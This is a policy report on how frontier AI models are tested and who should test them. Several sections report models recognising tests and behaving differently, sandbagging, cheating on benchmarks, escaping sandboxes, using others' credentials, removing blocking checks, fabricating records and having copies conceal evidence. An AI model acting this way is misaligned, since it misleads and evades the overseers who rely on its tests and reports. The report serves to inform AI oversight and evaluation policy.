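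METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Quoting only the 11.3 hours would make the result look much more certain than METR thought it was.

The cheating was itself a finding. A company choosing a model to write software might care more about whether the model would fake a result than about its time horizon.

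### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for propensity tests. If the model behaves better because it has recognised the test, the result will make it look safer than it is.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo researcher Hobbhahn. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, not to teach it about tests.

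The researchers then edited the model's written reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. The model broke rules covertly more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks into other reasoning. Neither change eliminated the behaviour, so awareness was only part of the explanation.

Anthropic found something similar that autumn in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model that it associated with fake or suspicious content, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its ethical principles, but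 said it couldn't rule out that this awareness had lowered the measured rate of deception.

#### The newest measurements

Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. This is the highest recent figure for a Claude model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with Apollo's 20.6%, which is based on what a model wrote in its reasoning.

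Cheema pointed out that Anthropic said little or nothing about how awareness of being tested had changed the model's choices. A reader who knows only that it affected 43% of the transcripts can't tell whether to adjust the safety scores up or down, or by how much.

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With so many scenarios, chance can't explain the drop. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes this encouraging result harder to interpret. Anthropic said the suspicion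 made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured awareness and sandbox behaviour in different tests.

An outside experiment gives more direct evidence that Anthropic's newest model behaves differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, artificial scenario,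 and its author called the findings very tentative.

#### Awareness can also make a model look worse

OpenAI's researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned the possibility of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

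The models' behavior seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but the study is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

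A wider review, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), also found mixed evidence about the effect on behaviour. In one experiment it describes, models trained on documents about how evaluations work then scored better on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test.

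Chinese models have this problem too. In a few months, they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

#### Making tests more realistic

Testers can try to build scenarios that a model won't recognise as tests, but a model may treat even a realistic scenario as fake. Hobbhahn described a test in which one of OpenAI's o4-mini models rejected the idea that a model called o4 existed. His team had to change the scenario until it fitted the model's mistaken assumptions. He also worried that attempts to reduce models' awareness of being tested might only stop them from mentioning it.

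Sometimes a test is inconclusive. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo examined two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, partly because of evaluation awareness.

METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need other evidence, for example from deep access to the developer's internal systems, to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour.

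### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is mainly a problem for capability tests, because a dangerous model could look too weak to need strong safeguards.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considered two ways a model could underperform on tests in its 2026 Risk Report. A person could instruct the model to do so, or the model could choose to do so itself, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it would face. Anthropic also thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than its measurements showed.

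So far, the evidence that models can underperform is stronger than the evidence that they choose to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, underperformed without being detected after OpenAI's staff pushed it to evade monitoring. Even so, the ability to underperform weakens any argument that a model is safe merely because it failed a test, since a model that successfully hides its ability can get the same score as one that lacks it.

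Testers can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, such as failing an easy task after solving harder ones. Fine-tuning the model or examining its internal workings can also help, but none of these methods can prove that a model did its best. A success is much easier to trust, because a model can't fake solving a task that has a reliable check.

### What tests before release can't cover

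Customers may connect a model to tools and systems that the testers never saw. Infobae reported a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security notifications too and switched them off. Testing the model's coding ability or its resistance to jailbreaks would not have revealed this problem, which came from the combination of instruction, tool and permission.

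Fine-tuning after a test can change the model, and even well-intentioned training can have side effects. In the work that Hobbhahn described, some alignment training at least doubled the rate of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3.

Tests of one agent at a time can miss what happens when many work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Testers could run larger groups of agents, but they can't reproduce every combination that customers might create.

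Testers also cannot list every kind of misuse in advance. A few dozen people working for a month will think of fewer ideas than millions of users, some of whom know much more about certain subjects.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber tests.

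### Finding problems after release

Monitoring real use avoids some difficulties of artificial tests, because the tools and consequences are real and models suspect a test much less often. OpenAI also gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these auditors found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user.

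A developer can see only what its monitors can detect, so outside reports are useful too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers can't find all the critical flaws in their own systems, especially when people use them in unexpected ways. Outside experts and ordinary users know about a wider range of subjects and can find problems faster.

Reporting a flaw is harder than it should be. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed, and some people published jailbreaks on social media instead.

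Reporting a jailbreak is particularly inefficient when it works on several companies' models, because the person who finds it has to report it to each company separately. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that lets people send one report to several developers and security organisations. It collects details that developers need to reproduce the problem, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another product. A better form can speed up reporting, but the developer still has to investigate and fix the flaw.

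For open-weight models, all of this may come too late, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have or monitor how they use them.

Reports about open-weight models are still worth collecting because they can be used to warn likely targets, help hosting companies block some misuse and improve the developer's next model. Flaws in hosted models can also be an early sign of problems that open-weight models may have a few months later.

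## Who should do the testing?

None of the four main candidates has everything a tester needs. The US government's civilian testing centre has skilled staff but little money, and it has stopped publishing its findings. The National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows more about real attacks, but it works in secret and wants to use the models itself. UK AISI has more money than the US centre and publishes more, but it needs the cooperation of American companies and, in practice, of the White House. Private evaluators can study a developer closely only while the developer agrees. A civilian agency that can borrow security-cleared experts from the NSA looks like the best choice to lead, provided that testers outside its control can check its work.

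### How the candidates compare

Every tester needs technical expertise and, for some risks, classified knowledge, such as how foreign hackers get into well-defended networks. It should be independent of the developer and of politicians who would prefer a particular answer. It also needs enough people and computing power to test several models at once. Outsiders have to take its results on trust unless it publishes at least some of them.

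| | Civilian agency (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Intelligence agency (NSA) | Foreign partner (UK AISI) | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong but small team | Very strong on hacking, less obviously so on biology | Broad, with a long record of published tests | Often deep in one field, such as deception by models |
| Secret knowledge | Can borrow it from other agencies | Has its own | Has British sources | Little, unless a government shares it |
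| Independence | Free of developers, exposed to the White House | Free of developers, but a user of their models | Free of the White House, but dependent on access to American models | Free of government, but dependent on developers for access and often for income |
| Capacity | About $10 million a year | Probably large, but secret | Roughly $80 million a year | Usually a few people per project |
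| Openness | Published until June 2026 | Very little | Publishes regularly | Depends on the contract |

### CAISI's present condition

By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put this year's total nearer $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. By that estimate, UK AISI had almost six times as much money, and it had more than three times the staff.

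The centre's yearly allocation of $10 million is small for this work. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to analyse a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which is equal to 4% of that allocation. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN in May that the centre had far less staff and computing power than the companies it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought that the new agreements with developers might help by bringing in more resources.

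The centre has also lost two leaders this year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, has been acting head since. Some of the remaining staff are highly regarded, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment and is now the centre's head of AI safety.

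The centre stopped publishing reports in June. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told it to halt its public reports while agencies put the June 2026 order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in the Hindustan Times. The agencies finished the framework around the start of August, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

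The White House has taken a bigger part in running the centre. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

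More details may come out next year. Democrats take over the committees in both chambers in January, and their incoming chairs have promised to examine ties between the White House and industry, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Does it help to be close to the White House?

Critics fear that political appointees will change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter would favour secrecy and push aside concerns about privacy, consumers and civil rights.

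The critics have not produced a case in which someone altered a test result, and their best evidence concerns staff. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought Burns lost his job because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, the White House chose the leader of a technical body partly because of a quarrel with one of the companies that body tests.

Supporters of the move think it could give the centre more authority and perhaps more money. They have a good point about authority. When the government acted against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, the centre had apparently tested the model only days before, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, neither seems to have had much effect on the outcome, which depended on an argument among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.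 Nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

More money is less likely, since Congress sets the budget. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million. An earlier draft proposed $100 million, but a House rule against exceeding the appropriators' ceiling kept that figure out. By mid-September none of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena.

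A testing body can be close to a head of government and still publish its work. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises Britain's prime minister on AI, yet UK AISI publishes its tests and has even published an account of its own agents' misbehaviour on the internet. But CAISSI has moved closer to the president without a permanent director, a mandate in law or permission to publish, so it has little protection if someone in the White House dislikes a result.

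### What the NSA would add

The June 2026 order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. It gives the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, only a consulting role in designing the process, according to the Federal Register text. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

However, the order does not put the NSA or any other agency in sole charge of testing. Developers give early access to "the Federal Government", and CAISSI also takes part in the reviews. The American AI Security Act would go further and make the NSA the official reviewer.

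"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He said that the agency was in talks with leading developers but did not confirm that any of them had given it an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). However, by May the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use.

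The best argument for the NSA is that its staff break into defended networks and protect others from attack. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy network, nobody was watching for intruders, so it was hard to say what the result meant for a real target. NSA staff, who have to avoid real defenders, could make a better estimate. They could also recognise when a model had found a method that only a few governments were known to use. Because they have security clearances, they can build such knowledge into the tests.

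Classified benchmarks are also much less likely than published ones to end up in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published tests, and a model may then do well because it has seen the answers.

Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). This is a more convincing argument for giving the NSA access than for putting it in charge of the review, because an agency can study a model to defend the country without deciding how dangerous the model is.

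The NSA also has a conflict of interest. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In May he set up a task force to get commercial AI models onto the two organisations' most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A spy agency would be drawn to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, even though that skill would worry a safety tester. If the NSA found such flaws during a review, it might want to use some of them before telling the software's makers. The June 2026 order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse, with the NSA's involvement, to confirm flaws and distribute repairs, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether the agency sent it every flaw it found.

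The NSA's expertise is also narrower than the job it would have under the American AI Security Act, which covers weapons as well as hacking. It would need scientists from other agencies for much of the work.

Moving the work to security agencies would not keep politics out of it either. The Brennan Center thinks a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership last year could weaken the agency's ability to coordinate the tests. CISA, which shares responsibility for the framework, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

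### The case for a civilian agency

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte chose a civilian body in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. The draft would have written CAISI into law and let it make rules as well as issue guidelines, according to the law firm Haug Partners. A civilian agency has to explain its rules in public, and affected companies can usually comment on them before they take effect, whereas the NSA's threshold for a covered model goes through no such process.

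Publishing evaluations also makes them more useful, because researchers can check them for mistakes and businesses can use them to choose between products. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made this argument in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios published on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American firms avoid them. Most of those firms would never have known about the weaknesses if the work had been classified.

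Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* also raises a privacy concern, objecting that the order gives agencies such as the NSA early, privileged access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. But the NSA could learn much of the same information from a model after its release, so early testing probably adds only a little to this risk. The article's complaint about CAISI's silence is stronger, because NIST's mission is to advance measurement and standards for the public's benefit, which is hard to do without publishing anything.

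OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger CAISI. The company has worked with the centre for years and says CAISI can do sophisticated tests. But OpenAI has an interest in who does the testing too, because developers may expect security officials to be quicker to call a model risky and slow its launch.

The dispute is largely about whether a civilian agency can get the secret knowledge it lacks. To some extent CAISI already can, through classified tests with evaluators from other agencies. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, national security experts from different agencies who regularly give feedback, according to NIST. The NSA can fairly easily lend people and test questions to a civilian centre, but a spy agency would find it much harder to start explaining its methods to the public. This favours having a civilian agency lead, with the NSA running the most sensitive cyber tests. Budd recommended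 something similar when he asked the White House to let the two agencies work together and to publish what it could.

The Commerce Department may not be the right place for the centre. Its main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with advice to hold back a profitable product. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has its own national security experts and supercomputers, so moving the centre there could also help with capacity.

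### The dispute over British access

UK AISI could provide a check on American testers, but in September 2026 the White House showed how easily it could interrupt that. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

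When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, it told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before launch. That may still have been consistent with US policy if American agencies had already finished testing it.

It is less certain whether the companies submitted the models they launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But his account relied on Politico's sources, and neither company had confirmed it to him. According to The Indian Express, the British government never said that the institute had lost access more widely.

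The American position has some logic. An unreleased model with new hacking skills could help anyone who obtained it, so the government would want to repair its own systems first. Each additional organisation with access also gives thieves another target. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had tested American models for more than two years. The institute routinely tells developers about flaws, so delaying its tests also delays repairs that protect American customers.

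The US government relented within weeks. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister who announced the change on 12 October, had lobbied for it, according to The Telegraph, and he credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute then tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so the arrangement has worked at least once for OpenAI.

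Britain's access to models still depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, and the White House could make the same request again. Britain has no major AI developer and little to bargain with except the quality of its tests. A written agreement between the British and American governments would make that access more secure, especially if it limited how long American agencies could hold a model before British testers got it.

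### Joint tests and mutual recognition

Governments can share the work in two ways. In a joint test, two countries' institutes examine the same model at about the same time and exchange results. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the other's test instead of doing its own.

Joint testing mainly saves the developer's time. The company can prepare one set of model versions, answer most technical questions once and address both institutes' findings together. The institutes can also divide the work. In 2025, for example, UK AISI concentrated on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse while CAISI looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent. Neither team could easily have done both jobs as thoroughly in the same period.

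Mutual recognition would save more, because the second country would need hardly any staff or computing power. But it would remove the benefit of a second opinion, which can be large. If a good team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, one team would miss it 40% of the time, while two independent teams would both miss it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The benefit shrinks if the teams use the same tools and think alike. CAISI has adopted some of UK AISI's sandboxing software, so even separate tests may miss a few of the same flaws.

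There is some evidence that testing by a second country helps. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, but its results may have been kept secret. Still, if Britain had accepted American tests of those models instead of running its own, the companies might not have learned about the flaws UK AISI found before launch.

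Recognition would also spread one country's mistakes to the others. If officials in Washington softened a finding, officials in London would base their decision on the softened version. Developers might look for whichever country had the easiest test and ask the rest to accept the result. Even the result of an honest test might not apply elsewhere, since it depends on the exact version of the model, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed about 24-fold because of the treatment of cheating alone.

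A sensible compromise would be for institutes to accept each other's routine results and repeat the most important tests. The second institute would need the full transcripts and settings as well as the score, to see how the first reached its conclusions. Secrecy limits such sharing, even between allies. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American and British institutes published different amounts of their findings. Both governments would also have to decide which classified tests they could share.

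### Private evaluators

Private evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Irregular is a commercial security firm that works for several developers. Such a firm has a reason not to upset its customers, although its reputation would also suffer if it missed a serious problem.

Outsiders often find it hard to learn about the relationships between developers and evaluators. Developers usually give access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, according to Brundage and colleagues, and can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer needs permission to see an unreleased model, and a developer that disliked its report could choose someone else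 next time.

Private evaluators have varying control over what they publish. METR has wide freedom at Anthropic, SecureBio needs permission there, and Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are somewhere in between. Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra, but it was Anthropic that told the public about Irregular's badly configured tests of Claude. A report from a private evaluator should therefore state who paid for the work, who chose its scope and whether anyone removed anything from the report.

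Outside evaluators can make up for some of the government's weaknesses. They can hire specialists without going through federal recruitment, and the White House cannot dismiss their directors. During three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found a way around the company's monitoring that a tester using the model over a network would probably have missed.

#### Can they replace the government?

Representative Josh Gottheimer said on 17 November that the private sector cannot do the testing because it lacks the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk. A year earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had warned that the private sector lacked national security knowledge. It also thought that technical skill in AI was concentrated in a few companies while the government struggled to catch up (CNAS, 2025).

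Gottheimer is right that private testing teams are small. OpenAI's programme gives Apollo six people, and METR's team at Anthropic is the same size. But the government's civilian testers are also short of people and money. His bill would give the work to the NSA, which has more of both but would still need to recruit people who understand frontier models. Those people are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than the NSA can.

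Private evaluators' lack of security clearances is an obstacle that the government could largely remove. An American firm can get clearances only if a federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for specific classified work. Defence companies routinely do such work. The government could sponsor a few private evaluators to run classified tests, although the vetting would take time and foreign staff might not qualify.

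A bigger problem is that a private evaluator can tell a company its model is dangerous but can't make the company act on the warning. It also shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to accept, because voters can't remove it. Evaluators can find the facts for the government, but officials have to make that decision.

#### Accreditation

Accreditation means a trusted body checks an evaluator's competence and independence before others rely on its reports. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialties, so that a group skilled in biology would not automatically qualify to audit a company's computer security. Smaller groups could work together to cover all the fields needed.

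They also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor.

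Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their proposals therefore deserve careful examination, but much of what they recommend would restrict auditors more than the current system does. Payment is the least settled part. Even an accredited auditor has a reason to please a developer that pays it directly. It could help if developers paid into a shared fund and the oversight body assigned the auditors.

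California has started to build its own system. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, on independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405, on enrolling AI auditors with the state. A public register can help customers identify an auditor and check for complaints, but it can show that the auditor is competent to test a frontier model only if the state also sets a demanding standard. Two months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that California still needed stronger evaluators. The report supported the approach behind the state's earlier law, SB 53, which leaves companies to design their own precautions and lets public bodies check their claims.

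Federal proposals also combine private testing with public oversight. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed auditors, and the earlier Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license them. That draft would have required large developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The White House is considering something similar. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But to check an auditor's work, the government needs technical staff who could do the audit themselves. With $10 million a year, CAISSI could repeat only a small part of that work.

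## Which developers should be covered, and which should help write the rules?

Reviews should cover any developer whose model has dangerous abilities, regardless of the company's size or whether it publishes the model's weights. Many more companies should have a say in the rules than have to submit models. American practice in 2026 has fallen short on both counts. State laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the August 2026 framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and the White House has shown the text mainly to very large firms. The EU's AI Act applies more widely, but it relies mostly on the amount of computation used in training, which is a rough measure.

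### Being reviewed, being consulted and getting early access

People who complain that the government has left smaller firms out may mean that these firms can't get their own models reviewed, that they had no chance to comment on the rules, or that they have to wait for the public release of other companies' models while trusted partners get them early.

Reviews, early access and consultation each need their own list of participants. An electricity company may need early access to a strong hacking model so that it can repair its systems, but it has no model to submit for review. A startup with a weak model doesn't justify 30 days of a government tester's time, yet it may have useful comments on rules that could apply to it next year. Consultation mostly takes officials' reading time, whereas reviews occupy scarce experts. Each trusted partner given early access adds another place from which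 a model, or a list of the flaws it has found, could leak.

The largest companies can fill all three roles. Google has given the government a model before release and, as a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, has received Claude Mythos Preview. It also commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A small developer may have none of these opportunities.

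### How a rule can pick out developers

Lawmakers can decide which developers to cover based on what a model can do, how much computation went into training it, how much its developer earns or how the developer releases it.

A model's capability is the criterion closest to what people worry about, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it is capable enough to require safety testing. A threshold based on capability therefore depends on an inexpensive preliminary test or on developers reporting their own results honestly.

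Training computation is easier to establish. For a typical language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens in the training text. A regulator who knows both numbers can work out the total before anyone tests the model. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models each year. A small model can also gain a lot of ability with little computation if it is trained on the outputs of a larger one.

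Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below any revenue threshold. Revenue does show which companies can afford to comply, and roughly how many people use their products.

The type of release affects what a developer can do about a problem after launch. It doesn't show how capable the model is.

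California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on training computation and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. If it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it counts as large and has to meet the law's main requirements. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic information about new models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds for large developers, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to as well.

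The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, number of users and other factors. The Act has no revenue threshold for the duties that apply to these models.

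### How the rules would treat a small developer

Suppose a company called Tarnbrook has 40 employees and $15 million in annual revenue. Its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and has trained on 40 trillion tokens. That training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³), and further training brings the total to 3 × 10²⁵. Tarnbrook is unusually good at training models to hack, and its model does as well as GPT-6 Astra on a hardened practice network. The company plans to sell access over the internet in the United States and Europe.

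| Rule | Does it reach Tarnbrook's closed model? | What if Tarnbrook publishes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No. Both computation and revenue are too low | Still no |
| RAISE Act, New York | No, for the same reasons | Still no |
| SB 315, Illinois | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Yes. The model is over 10²⁵ operations | Still yes. The Act's relief for open-source models ends at systemic risk |
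| August 2026 framework | Probably, but taking part is voluntary | No, according to press reports |
| White House Accord | No. Tarnbrook is not one of the six signatories | Still no |

If Tarnbrook stayed out of the European market, none of these rules would require it to test a model that could break into well-defended networks. The state laws still wouldn't apply if the model's hacking ability doubled. If training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California's lighter duties would apply, but the main ones wouldn't until Tarnbrook's revenue had grown more than thirtyfold.

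One advantage of the American federal approach is that the June 2026 order bases coverage on a model's cyber ability, so the director of the NSA could decide that Tarnbrook's model was covered despite the company's size. But Tarnbrook would have to know that the process existed, guess that its model might qualify and volunteer without having read the terms.

### What the framework reportedly covers

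The August 2026 framework reportedly covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that many companies with less advanced systems would likely fall outside it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) likewise reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it focuses on American developers' best products.

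The missing definition of "state of the art" matters because the phrase could mean a fixed level of ability or the best models available at the time. If only the best current models counted, another company's model that was as capable as GPT-6 Astra could escape review once GPT-6.2 Astra had surpassed that level, even though the other company's model would be as useful to a criminal as it would have been a few months earlier.

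A fixed level would avoid this problem but would cover more models every year as ordinary products reached it. Officials could raise the level once defenders had adapted, but they would have to do so openly so that developers could plan for it.

### The exemption for open models

According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The second provision doesn't require the first, because the government could promise never to restrict a released model and still offer its developer a test before release.

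One argument for the exclusion is that the scheme could never have reached the open models that worry Washington most, which come from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). Companies volunteer partly to stay on good terms with the American government, which matters little to a Chinese laboratory. The argument is convincing about Chinese developers, but it gives no reason to stop American ones from volunteering.

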